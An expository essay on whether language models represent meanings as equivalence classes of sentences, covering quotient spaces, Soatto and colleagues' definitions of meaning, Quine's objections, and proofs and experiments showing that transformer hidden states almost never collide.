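# Do language models represent meanings as equivalence classes of sentences?

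## Sentences, vectors and equivalence classes

"The bridge closed at noon because of the storm" and "Because of the storm, the bridge shut at midday" are paraphrases. People judge that they mean the same thing, although their words and word order differ. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns each sentence into lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. It is an open question whether the lists for these two sentences represent one shared meaning or only two different texts that lead to similar replies.

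*Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) starts from the observation that prompts with quite different wording tend to get consistent answers, and says it is unclear where in a model this stability arises and what form it takes. Similar answers can't settle this, because different computations can produce the same answer. For example, two sentences might both say that a bridge closed at noon, but only one might use the word "noon". A model should give the same answer for both when asked when the bridge closed, but different answers when asked whether the sentence contained "noon". A model that gets both questions right has kept the wording and also worked out its meaning. The question is therefore whether something inside the model is the same for both sentences, even though much else differs.

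*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by defining a meaning as an equivalence class of sentences. It claims that meanings form a quotient of the model's vector space, not a linear subspace of it. Judging this claim requires a rough idea of what a language model computes and an exact understanding of the mathematical terms.

### From text to vectors

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, after "so long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 44 percent, "the" 33 percent, "your" 15 percent and "that" 8 percent. To write, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. If it adds "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 77 percent.

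The units are tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are one token, but the German *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") takes three. Soatto and colleagues treat a sentence as a sequence of tokens that finishes with a special end token.

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text, using the previous layer's vectors at that position and at earlier ones. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers and hidden states of 16,384 numbers, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 1,260 hidden states.

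Anyone who wants a single vector for a sentence therefore has to choose one. The hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole text. For this reason, Dasgupta and colleagues use the last token's hidden state to represent the text, and compare this with averaging over all positions.

The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute its logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 in Llama 3.1). It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin use "embedding" for any vector that stands for the meaning of a token, phrase or sentence in context, while Soatto and colleagues use "embedding space" for the space of logits.

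All these computations depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it; Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. In pre-training, developers show the model an enormous body of text, over 15 trillion tokens in this case, and keep adjusting the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning is the further training that follows, on material that someone has chosen for a purpose. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages of it in current practice:

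- instruction tuning, on instructions paired with responses;
- preference alignment, on pairs of responses of which a person or another model has chosen one and rejected the other;
- reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear right answer, such as problems in mathematics or logic.

The difference between pre-training and fine-tuning matters for paraphrases. Pre-training includes no instruction to treat "closed at noon" and "shut at midday" alike, except any that happens to be in the text, but it might still lead a model to represent them similarly. Jurafsky and Martin describe the distributional hypothesis, an idea from the 1950s that words found in similar surroundings are likely to have similar meanings. For example, "difficult" and "hard" are both used of decisions and steep hills, so a learner who knows one word can work out the other. But this similarity comes in degrees, whereas any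 two sentences are either in the same equivalence class or not.

### Equivalence relations, classes and quotients

An equivalence relation is a relation with three properties. Each thing is related to itself. If a is related to b, then b is related to a. If a is related to b and b is related to c, then a is related to c.

"Born in the same year as" is an equivalence relation, but "born within a year of" is not, because it isn't transitive. If Ana was born in January 2000, Ben in October 2000 and Carla in June 2001, then Ana and Ben were born within a year of each other, and so were Ben and Carla, but Ana and Carla were born seventeen months apart. Closeness between vectors isn't transitive either. If two vectors count as close whenever the distance between them is within some fixed limit, a chain of close vectors can connect two that are far apart. Finding that paraphrases have nearby hidden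 states is therefore not enough to show that a model groups sentences into equivalence classes.

An equivalence class contains all the items that are equivalent to one another under a given equivalence relation. Every item in the collection belongs to exactly one class. The quotient is the set of these classes, so each class counts as a single member, however many items it contains.

Formulas of logic make a better first example than English sentences, because equivalence between formulas has an exact definition. People can argue for a long time over whether two English sentences mean the same thing. The letters p and q can each stand for a statement, and "and", "or" and "not" combine them into formulas. Two formulas are equivalent when each can be proved from the other. For example, "p and q" is equivalent to "q and p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algebraic Propositional Logic*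 (2016) lists the axioms needed for the proof. Two of them let us derive p and q separately from "p and q", and a third lets us join any two statements in either order, which gives "q and p". Swapping the letters in these steps proves the other direction.

There are infinitely many formulas in p and q, since one can always write a longer one, but they fall into only 16 classes. In classical logic, two formulas can each be proved from the other exactly when they have the same truth table. A table for two letters has four rows, each ending in "true" or "false", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tables.

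The logical connectives also apply to the classes in this quotient. One combines two classes with "and" by picking any formula from each, joining the two formulas with "and", and taking the class of the result. Any choice of formulas gives the same class. The same method works for "or" and "not", and logicians call the resulting system a Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra* (2002) sets out the construction in full. A property of formulas carries over to a class only if it is the same for all the class's members. Length does not carry over, because "p and q" and "(q and p) and p" belong to the same class but differ in length.

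Even in logic, however, the classes depend on which assumptions are chosen. Under the encyclopedia's definition, two sentences are equivalent when it follows from the assumptions that they are either both true or both false. "This triangle has equal sides" and "This triangle has equal angles" are equivalent if the assumptions include the theorems of geometry, but not by logic alone. Proof can't settle whether they have the same *meaning*, because that depends on which relation should count as sameness of meaning.

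### Two quotients of the plane

Hidden states and logits are vectors, so the quotients that matter for language models include quotients of vector spaces. A real vector space is a set whose members we can add together and multiply by any real number, under the usual rules of arithmetic. A linear subspace is a part of a vector space that is itself a vector space, so adding two of its members, or multiplying one by a real number, always gives another member. In the plane, the linear subspaces are the origin alone, every straight line through the origin, and the whole plane. The vertical line of points whose first coordinate is 3 is not a linear subspace, because doubling any of its points gives a first coordinate of 6.

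We can treat two points of the plane as equivalent when their first coordinates agree. The class of (1, 5) is then the vertical line through that point, and the quotient is the set of all vertical lines. To add two of these lines, we pick a point from each and find the line that contains their sum. The points (1, 5) and (2, −3) add up to (3, 2), which is on the line at 3. Picking (1, 0) and (2, 100) instead gives (3, 100), which is on the same line. Multiplying a line by a number works the same way. The lines add and scale like the numbers that mark their positions, so the quotient is a one-dimensional vector space.

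This works because two points count as the same here exactly when their difference lies on the vertical axis, which is a linear subspace. A quotient defined this way by a linear subspace is a linear quotient, and it is always a vector space.

We can also group the same points by which coordinate is larger, with ties going to the first coordinate. This rule divides the plane into two classes, the points on or below the rising diagonal and the points above it, so the quotient has two members. Soatto and colleagues use the rule to illustrate how a classifier, a procedure that assigns each item to a class, gives rise to an equivalence relation. They add the condition that the classes must be mutually exclusive, which a classifier can violate if it accepts every class whose score passes some threshold.

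Adding classes by adding their members now fails, because the result depends on which members are chosen. Adding (0, 1) from the upper class to (3, 1) from the lower class gives (3, 2), which is in the lower class, but adding (0, 5), also from the upper class, gives (3, 6), which is in the upper class. No other definition of addition would make these two classes a real vector space. If a real vector space contains a nonzero vector v, it also contains 2v, 3v, 4v and so on, all different, so it has either one member or infinitely many.

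Both kinds of quotient occur at the output of every language model. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the logits are points in the plane. Logits of (2, 1) give the first token a probability of 73 percent. So do logits of (5, 4), because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Two sets of logits give the same probabilities exactly when they differ by a multiple of (1, 1), so grouping logits by their probabilities gives a linear quotient whose classes are parallel diagonal lines. Grouping them only by which token has the highest logit reduces the quotient to two members. In that grouping, (2, 1) also shares a class with (9, 0), which gives the first token a probability of more than 99.9 percent.

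A quotient is therefore linear for some equivalence relations and not for others, and the vectors alone don't determine which. Strictly speaking, no quotient is a linear subspace, because the members of a subspace are vectors and the members of a quotient are classes. This is true of both the vertical lines and the two half-planes. But each vertical line can be matched with the point where it crosses the horizontal axis, which is a linear subspace, without losing anything. Learning that meanings form a quotient and not a subspace therefore tells us very little about their geometry until we know the relation.

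### Three questions in one

Whether language models represent meanings as equivalence classes is really three questions, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Any function sorts its inputs into equivalence classes, if two inputs count as equivalent when the function gives them the same output. In this sense, a language model trivially has equivalence classes of sentences. But these could be classes of one sentence each, or a single class containing every sentence, and neither grouping has anything to do with meaning. The substantive question is whether the model has classes that group differently worded sentences together while excluding sentences that mean something else.

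Equivalence classes depend on the relation that defines them. Two texts might count as equivalent because the model computes the same vector for both, gives every continuation the same probability after both, or answers some question about them in the same way, or because people have given them the same label. These relations can group texts differently. Identical hidden states at the last position of the final layer guarantee the same probabilities for the next token, but two texts can share a most likely next token and have very different hidden states. The bridge sentences could easily be in the same class under one relation and in different classes under another. For the classes to count as meanings, the relation must also roughly match what people count as a paraphrase.

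The quotient may be a finite set of labels, like the two half-planes, or a vector space, like the vertical lines. It may also be curved. If we leave out the origin and group the remaining points of the plane by their direction from it, the quotient is a circle. The shape matters for reading a meaning off a hidden state. With a linear quotient, some linear map sends all the members of a class to one point and different classes to different points, which removes differences of wording and keeps the meaning. No linear map can do this for the half-planes or the circle of directions. Researchers who look for a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states are hoping for something like a linear quotient.

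## The 2023 argument that meanings form a quotient

Soatto and colleagues arrived at their definition of meaning through control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a chosen state. They wanted to know whether a user could steer a chatbot into any state by choosing the right prompts. Almost all sequences of tokens are gibberish, and it hardly matters whether a chatbot can reach those, so they needed a way to restrict the question to meaningful states. The definition they chose is simple enough to use in proofs, and they call it "simplistic" in the abstract of a talk about the work. We can judge the definition, and the claim about its geometry, without the results on steering.

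### From scores to classes

The definition is based on a function φ, called a discriminant in the paper, that takes a piece of data and returns a vector. A classifier then uses the vector to choose a class, for example by picking the largest coordinate.

In a language model, φ takes a text and returns one number for each token in the vocabulary. In the paper's main equation, these numbers are the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, but in a footnote they are logits. For a given text, the two differ only by a constant added to every number, so the same token has the largest number either way.

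Under Definition 1, the meaning of a sentence is the set of all sentences that φ puts in the same class as it. Soatto and colleagues reason that people can explain what a sentence means only by producing other sentences, and that none of these is the official version. They identify the meaning with the whole class because the relations between the sentences are what matter. Two sentences can have the same meaning without sharing a single token, if φ puts them in the same class.

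The definition gives meanings only to complete sentences, those that finish with an end token, so φ can be used in two ways. While the text is unfinished, φ scores the possible next tokens. After the end token there is nothing left to predict, so developers can train the model to use the same scores to classify the whole sentence, for example by giving the highest score to the token "toxic" after some sentences and to "safe" after others. One can still get a provisional meaning for an unfinished text by adding the end token.

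Pre-training prepares φ only for the first job, and Soatto and colleagues conclude that a pre-trained model contains no meanings. They allow it only an equivalence between sentences that give similar log-probabilities for the next token. This isn't strictly an equivalence relation, because similarity isn't transitive.

The classes must therefore come from somewhere else. Soatto and colleagues hold that meaning is never in the data, and that something outside the data has to attribute it. They contrast text with images. A robot whose camera shows what looks like a chair can try to sit on it, and failure would be evidence that it isn't a chair, though success wouldn't prove that it is. We can't test a sentence this way, because it came from a human brain that we can't experiment on, and we can only collect more sentences from that brain. In practice, people supply the outside standard by scoring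 or ranking sentences, or by writing sentences for the model's output to match. Fine-tuning builds their judgments into φ, which then extends them to sentences that nobody has judged.

### The largest-score rule with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, so φ returns three logits, and that two sentences have the same meaning when the same token has the largest logit for both. The table shows four possible outputs.

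| Logits | Probabilities | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | first token |
| (5, 1, 0) | 97.6%, 1.8%, 0.7% | first token |
| (1.01, 1, 0) | 42.5%, 42.1%, 15.5% | first token |
| (1, 1.01, 0) | 42.1%, 42.5%, 15.5% | second token |

The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0) are 3 apart but in the same class. The vectors (1.01, 1, 0) and (1, 1.01, 0) are only about 0.014 apart and give almost the same probabilities, but they are in different classes. Distance between vectors is therefore a poor guide to whether two sentences have the same meaning under this rule, and finding that paraphrases are far apart would not show that they belong to different classes.

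The rule also allows no more meanings than there are tokens. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows at most 128,000 classes, which is plenty for labels such as "toxic" and "safe" but far too few to give every distinct statement its own class. If a model only sorts sentences into toxic and safe, "The bridge closed at noon" has the same meaning as "Two plus two is four". Definition 1 permits this because it covers any classifier whose classes don't overlap, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the classes have anything to do with paraphrase.

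### What the geometric claims establish

Soatto and colleagues claim that the embedding space of meanings in a well-trained model has words as its coordinate axes and is Euclidean, which means that distances in it are ordinary straight-line distances (Claim 2). A model is "well-trained" if every sentence it generates with more than some threshold probability is one that a person could have written and posted on the internet. They add that meanings are still not linear, because they form a quotient of this space rather than a linear subspace of it (Remark 6).

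The first half of Claim 2 is true of the vectors that φ returns, which are lists of real numbers with the usual distance between them, but it isn't true of the classes. Two different points in a Euclidean space are always some distance apart. In the three-token example, however, we can choose a vector from the first token's class and one from the second token's class that are as close together as we like, so the distance between these two different classes is zero.

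The second half holds largely by construction, since φ returns one coordinate per token. Soatto and colleagues add that pre-training aligns each output with the axis of the token that came next. This is roughly right when only one continuation is plausible. But a model that gives "all" 44 percent and "the" 33 percent after "so long and thanks for" should have two high coordinates, because both words do follow that phrase.

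Claim 2 also departs slightly from Definition 1, which groups sentences, because the argument for Claim 2 groups vectors in the embedding space. This difference matters for Remark 6. Soatto and colleagues cap sentence length, and the vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many sentences and finitely many classes of them. A real vector space with more than one member has infinitely many, so these classes can't form one unless every sentence means the same thing. Remark 6 is therefore correct for Definition 1, but for a reason unrelated to language or how models are trained.

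Whether classes of vectors form a linear quotient depends on the relation that defines them. Grouping logits by their probabilities gives a linear quotient, but grouping them by the largest score doesn't.

The example in Remark 6 doesn't show which kind of quotient meanings form. Soatto and colleagues point out that φ of a two-token text is generally not the sum of φ of the first token and φ of the second, so joining two texts doesn't correspond to adding their vectors. Linearity of the quotient is a different property, and each can hold without the other. Suppose that φ sends "hot" to (1, 0), "dog" to (2, 0) and "hot dog" to (10, 0), and that two vectors count as the same when their first coordinates agree. The vectors don't add up, since 1 + 2 is not 10, yet the quotient is the set of vertical lines, which is a vector space. Now suppose that φ does add up the vectors of a text's tokens,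 and that two vectors count as the same when the same coordinate is larger. The quotient then has only two members, so it isn't linear.

It is also unclear whether anyone should want the vectors to add up. Addition ignores order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would get the same vector. Soatto and colleagues note that one can build an embedding with this additive property, so they don't claim that every embedding must lack it. Their example also doesn't fit Definition 1, because it concerns single tokens and unfinished texts, which have no meaning under that definition.

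Soatto and colleagues conclude from Remark 6 that, because meanings don't form a vector space, there is no reason to expect them to be linearly separable in the embedding space, with flat boundaries between them. Their own largest-score rule is a counterexample. It puts the boundary between any two classes in the plane where those classes' logits are equal, so a linear test can separate the classes even though the quotient isn't linear. The conclusion might hold for a model before fine-tuning, but the reason would be that nobody has yet fitted its scores to the annotators' classes, not the structure of the quotient.

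Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that Claim 2 is "simply a consequence of how we define meanings and how we train LLMs". The claim is therefore only as informative about language models as the definition of meaning it rests on, which changed over the next two years.

### Three definitions from overlapping authors

Two of the four authors, Liu and Soatto, soon tried a different relation. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) represents a text by the scores a model gives to its possible continuations. The score of a continuation is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a continuation of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.08 has a score of the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. Two texts have the same representation when the model gives every possible continuation the same score after both.

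Liu and colleagues explain that the next token alone isn't enough to distinguish meanings, because "the" is often the most likely next token whatever the text was about. Only longer continuations show the difference. Liu and colleagues connect this idea to automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines that read strings of symbols. In automata theory, two beginnings of a string are equivalent when exactly the same endings turn both into valid strings. If a valid string must contain an even number of a's, then "ab" and "bbba" are equivalent, because each needs an odd number of a's to follow. The classes of this relation are called Nerode classes.

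The third definition is the strictest about vectors. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) defines the meaning of a text as the set of all texts that φ maps to the identical vector. All four of the 2023 paper's authors also worked on this one, and it cites the 2023 paper as the source of the definition, although the worked rule in the 2023 paper only required the same largest coordinate. The published version, *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025), keeps the equation but also offers the distribution over continuations as an alternative, and its abstract equates a meaning with a Nerode class.

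These relations group texts differently. Take a text A with logits of (2, 1, 0) and compare it with three others, using logits as the vector:

| Text | Logits | Predictions further on | Same largest score as A | Same continuations as A | Identical vector to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (2, 1, 0) | different from A's | yes | no | yes |
| C | (3, 2, 1) | the same as A's | yes | yes | no |
| D | (5, 1, 0) | different from A's | yes | no | no |

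Text B can exist because a model's later predictions depend on the whole text, not only on its last vector. "The bridge closed at noon." and "The choir sang at noon." might produce exactly the same next-token scores, with "The" scoring highest. Once "The" is added to both, the highest-scoring token could be "storm" after the first sentence and "audience" after the second.

Text C's vector differs from A's only because every logit is higher by 1, which doesn't change the probabilities. If φ returned log-probabilities, as in the 2023 paper's main equation, A and C would both have the vector (−0.41, −1.41, −2.41). Whether they share a meaning under the third definition therefore depends on whether φ returns logits or log-probabilities, which the 2023 paper leaves unclear. This choice made no difference under the largest-score rule.

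Whether meanings appear before or after fine-tuning also depends on which relation between sentences is used to define them. According to the 2023 paper on steering, a pre-trained model has no meanings. Liu and colleagues apply the continuation definition to pre-trained models, without human labels, and find that the resulting similarities agree fairly well with human judgments. The two papers define "meaning" differently, so this result doesn't refute the steering paper.

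The class sizes also differ. The largest-score rule gives a few enormous classes, while grouping texts with identical vectors gives tiny ones. Later theorems show that in a typical model each of these tiny classes contains only one text. Neither kind of class looks much like a set of paraphrases. The continuation definition seems closer, but taken strictly it also makes the classes too small. It would separate the two bridge sentences, because "The last sentence contained the word 'noon'" is a more natural continuation of one than of the other.

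### Who decides what counts as the same

The idea that a meaning is a class of sentences is older than language models. Philosophers sometimes use "proposition" to mean what a sentence expresses, and one proposal identifies a proposition with the class of all sentences that have the same meaning as a given sentence. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extended edition of *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner, a psychologist, objects that this doesn't explain meaning, because we can't tell whether a sentence belongs to the class without knowing what it means.

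The philosopher Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, asked what could serve as a standard of synonymy. He thought a dictionary couldn't, because a lexicographer defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" on the grounds that people already use the two alike. The entry therefore reports the synonymy without explaining it.

Another candidate test for synonymy is whether two expressions are interchangeable, meaning that swapping one for the other never turns a truth into a falsehood. Quotation is a problem for this test because "bachelor" has fewer than ten letters and "unmarried man" doesn't. Quine is willing to set such cases aside by treating a quoted word as an indivisible unit, much as we might set aside the continuation about "noon".

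Quine finds a deeper problem in the language that the test uses. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps apply to the same animals, though they differ in meaning. In a language that can only describe which things a word applies to, swapping them would never change whether a sentence is true. Adding "necessarily" to the language separates them, since it isn't a necessary truth that whatever has a heart has a kidney. But to use "necessarily" in this way, we must already know which sentences are true by virtue of meaning, and Quine wanted synonymy to help explain that. He writes that the argument is "not flatly circular, but something like it".

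Quine also doubted that meanings would be of much use as objects even if we found a standard, because we could use the standard without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* presents a similar reply to people who infer propositions from synonymy. Two red things have something in common, but it doesn't follow that there is a further thing, redness, to which both are related. Likewise, once we fix an equivalence relation, set theory guarantees that its classes exist, but only measurements of a language model can show whether anything inside it corresponds to a class.

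Soatto and colleagues answer Quine's demand for a standard by saying that human annotators supply it. They liken a labeled dataset to a set of axioms, in which the labels define the meanings and the trained model extends them to new sentences. This resembles the one kind of definition Quine finds perfectly clear, where someone introduces a new symbol and declares what it abbreviates. A developer can likewise declare that two sentences count as the same if the annotators gave them the same label.

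The declaration gives the model a definite target, but Skinner's objection still partly applies, because the annotators must understand the sentences before they can label them. The declaration also doesn't make synonymy the target. The datasets in the paper's experiments record which of two replies people preferred, for example because it was less harmful, but a recipe and a weather report can both be harmless even though they mean different things.

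Researchers can instead choose the relation themselves. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses five relations, with a set of 150 groups for each. Each group has one anchor sentence and 50 neighbors. In the first set, the neighbors keep the anchor's meaning but vary its words and grammar, and in the second they keep its grammatical form but vary the meaning. Each of the other three sets keeps one thing fixed: the relations described (while changing who or what they involve), the surrounding discourse, or the task. "The bridge closed at noon because of the storm" would be grouped with its paraphrases in the first set, and with sentences such as "The shop opened at dawn because of the festival" in the second. The researchers choose the groups without using distances inside the model, so they can then test how the model treats each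 kind of sameness. Someone still has to judge whether each neighbor in the first set preserves the anchor's meaning.

People don't always agree on that judgment, as Soatto and colleagues concede at the end of their paper. They regard simple rearrangements of a sentence as unproblematic. For paraphrases that depend on meaning, they accept that people will sort the same sentences differently, and that this calls for distributions over equivalence classes instead of the classes themselves.

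This is a larger concession than it may seem, because pooled judgments need not form an equivalence relation even when each person's judgments do. Suppose that three annotators sort these sentences:

- A: "The bridge closed at noon."
- B: "The bridge shut at noon."
- C: "The bridge shut around noon."

Ana cares about the exact time, so she groups A with B and leaves C apart. Ben ignores both differences and groups all three together. Carla thinks "shut" and "closed" differ but ignores "around", so she groups B with C. Two of the three annotators equate A with B, and two equate B with C, but only Ben equates A with C. The majority view therefore isn't transitive and doesn't define equivalence classes. A distribution keeps all three groupings and gives each a weight of one third. Under it, A and B share a meaning with probability two thirds, so whether they belong to the same class is no longer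 a yes-or-no fact.

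## Why two different texts almost never share a vector

Under the strictest of the three definitions, a meaning is an exact class, the set of all texts that a model maps to exactly the same vector. Whether an exact class ever contains more than one text is a mathematical question that can be answered without judging what the texts mean, so disagreement about paraphrases does not affect it.

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most large language models, almost surely gives different texts different hidden states at the last position of the final layer. In other words, the map from texts to these states is injective. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of the model's initial parameters. Exceptions exist, but the probability of choosing one is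 zero.

Two different texts almost never share a vector, even though several parts of a transformer discard information. Layer normalization, which rescales vectors between steps, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) come out the same. But a model receives texts rather than arbitrary vectors, and there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. A function that gives some inputs the same output can still keep a smaller set of inputs distinct. Squaring, for example, gives 9 for both 3 and −3, but it gives different results for 1, 2 and 5. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise concludes that language models are not invertible on arbitrary inputs but are invertible when the inputs are suitably restricted.

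### How the proof works

A model with a single parameter θ might map one text to θ² and another to θ + 2. The two texts share a vector only when θ² = θ + 2, which happens at θ = 2 and θ = −1. If we pick θ at random from the real numbers between −10 and 10, the probability of picking either value is zero.

In a model with billions of parameters, the settings at which two texts share a vector can form curves and surfaces instead of isolated points. The argument still works if these settings have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in the plane. Nikolaou and colleagues show this using real-analytic functions. Near every point, such a function equals a convergent power series, which is like a polynomial with infinitely many terms. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.

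Functions with corners can behave differently. If the one-parameter model mapped the two texts to max(0, θ) and max(0, 2θ), the outputs would be equal for every θ ≤ 0, which is half the line, but different for every positive θ.

The operations in a standard transformer are real-analytic, and so are their combinations. For any two texts, the squared distance between their hidden states is therefore a real-analytic function of the parameters. To show that this function isn't zero everywhere, we need only one setting of the parameters that gives the two texts different hidden states.

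This is easy for "The bridge closed at noon." and "The bridge closed at noon?", which end in different tokens. We switch off all the layers, so the last hidden state is just the input vector for the last token plus a vector for its position. Then we give the two tokens different input vectors. We can separate texts of different lengths by giving their last positions different vectors.

"The bridge closed at noon." and "The bridge shut at noon." have the same last token and, if each word is one token, the same length. For this case, Nikolaou and colleagues use an attention head, a part of a layer that brings information from earlier positions to the current one. They set it so that the last position draws almost entirely on the third, where the texts first differ, and picks up a signal that depends on the token there. Real models don't need to look like this, because one such setting is enough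 to show that the distance between the two texts' vectors isn't zero for all parameter settings.

The argument so far covers one pair of texts, but it extends to all pairs of ten-token texts. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 10⁵¹ such texts, and far more pairs. The number of pairs is still finite, and each pair has exactly zero chance of colliding, so the chance of a collision anywhere among them is also zero. If the chance for each pair were tiny but not zero, a collision somewhere could be very likely.

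Training could still make two texts share a vector, because it moves the parameters away from their random starting values. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly takes a step in the direction that most rapidly reduces the model's error. Suppose the error is θ²/2. A step of size η then moves θ to (1 − η)θ. With η = 1, every starting value moves to 0, so a random start no longer prevents θ from landing on a value where two texts share a vector. With η = 0.1, the step multiplies θ by 0.9, so a random θ still has zero probability of landing on any particular value.

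Nikolaou and colleagues assume step sizes between 0 and 1 and prove that a training step can flatten volume in this way only on a set of measure zero. After any finite number of steps, the probability that the model gives two different texts the same vector is therefore still zero. This holds for any training examples, so supervised fine-tuning on human labels doesn't produce identical vectors either.

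von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to other smooth training methods and to the last position at every layer. At each layer, either some pair of texts collides whatever the parameters are, or almost all settings separate every pair. The input vectors before the first layer show how the first case can arise: they contain nothing about earlier tokens, so all texts of the same length with the same last token have the same vector there.

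### Searching for collisions in real models

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models from six families. They sampled 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the last-token hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found none at any layer. The table gives the distance between the closest two states in four of the models.

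| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

A random sample could easily miss the pairs of texts most likely to collide, so Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten texts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. They again found no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs for each of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. These texts are still a negligible share of all possible texts, so the tests support the theorem's relevance to real models but can't replace the proof.

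The distances in the table grow with depth, but so do the lengths of the hidden states, so larger distances don't necessarily mean that deeper layers separate texts better. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average hidden-state length, the separation stayed roughly constant across layers in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families. In a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch, 99 percent of texts had their nearest neighbor at least about a fifth of the average hidden-state length away, and this fraction showed no trend during training.

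In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the closest pairs were mostly pieces of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end. Nikolaou and colleagues found no comparably close pairs with clearly different content. We can learn little about paraphrases from this result, because a random sample of web pages and code contains few of them.

### Where the theorem stops

The requirement that the model be real-analytic excludes some older designs, including those that use max(0, x) inside their layers, but it matters little for current ones. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and all of them use real-analytic functions in their layers.

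One can also build collisions by hand. If "noon" and "midday" had exactly the same input vector, swapping one for the other would never change any hidden state. The model would then have exact classes with several members, some of them real paraphrases. Random initialization followed by ordinary training has probability zero of producing such a model.

The assumption of exact arithmetic is more serious, because computers round. The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates. If the computer stores each coordinate in 16 bits, there are at most 2 to the power of 65,536 different states. Choosing one of 128,000 tokens takes almost 17 bits, so there are more texts of 3,900 tokens than there are states. Some texts of that length, which is well within the model's limit, must therefore share a state. But nearly all of the possible texts are gibberish, so the counting argument is no reason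 to expect a collision between two that anyone would write.

Very repetitive texts are a more practical problem. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that, if information about position fades with distance, the two final states get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. Once the gap is smaller than the rounding error, the model can't respond to the two sequences differently.

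They illustrated this kind of failure with Gemini 1.5, a leading Google model at the time. When they asked for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row was about 300 digits long. Their theorem is compatible with injectivity, because a distance can shrink toward zero without reaching it. The rounding also doesn't group texts by meaning, since the difference between a row of 300 ones and a row of 301 ones matters when the task is to count them.

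Developers often round more coarsely to save memory, a practice called quantization. Rounding the parameters this way doesn't seem to merge texts. Nikolaou and colleagues found that storing Phi-4-mini's parameters in 4 bits raised the smallest distance between two texts' vectors in the final layer from 8.8 to 18.4.

Rounding the hidden states is riskier. Von Strauss proved that no two states can merge if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two. If they can move farther, the closest pair can merge. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rounding each coordinate to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits, which leaves only about 16 possible values, produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The method used a single scale for each layer, set by its largest coordinate, so a more careful 4-bit method might merge fewer. Rounding merges states whenever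 all their coordinates round to the same values, whether or not the texts mean the same thing.

### What is left of the definitions

The 2024 definition by identical vectors uses the model's output, while the theorem is about its last hidden state. Two texts with different hidden states could still give the same output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) addresses this by extending the theorem to next-token probabilities, in order to show that data a model generates under a hidden instruction can, in principle, identify that instruction. The proof is almost the same, except that the separating setting must also make the outputs differ, so it is chosen to make a different token score highest after each text. The result still assumes exact arithmetic.

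Two texts with different next-token probabilities must also have different logits, so it doesn't matter which of these φ returns. Either way, every exact class in a typical model has exactly one member. There are almost surely no other expressions that yield the same vector as a given one, although Liu and colleagues wrote that there are "countably many". The 2024 definition therefore gives any two different texts different meanings, even "The bridge closed at noon." and "The bridge shut at noon."

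The continuation definition has the same problem if applied strictly. A single token counts as a continuation, so any difference in next-token probabilities puts two texts in different classes.

Definitions based on a classifier can still put different texts in the same class, because different vectors can have the same largest coordinate. There are about 10⁵¹ texts of ten tokens and only 128,000 tokens that could score highest, so an average class contains about 10⁴⁶ of these texts.

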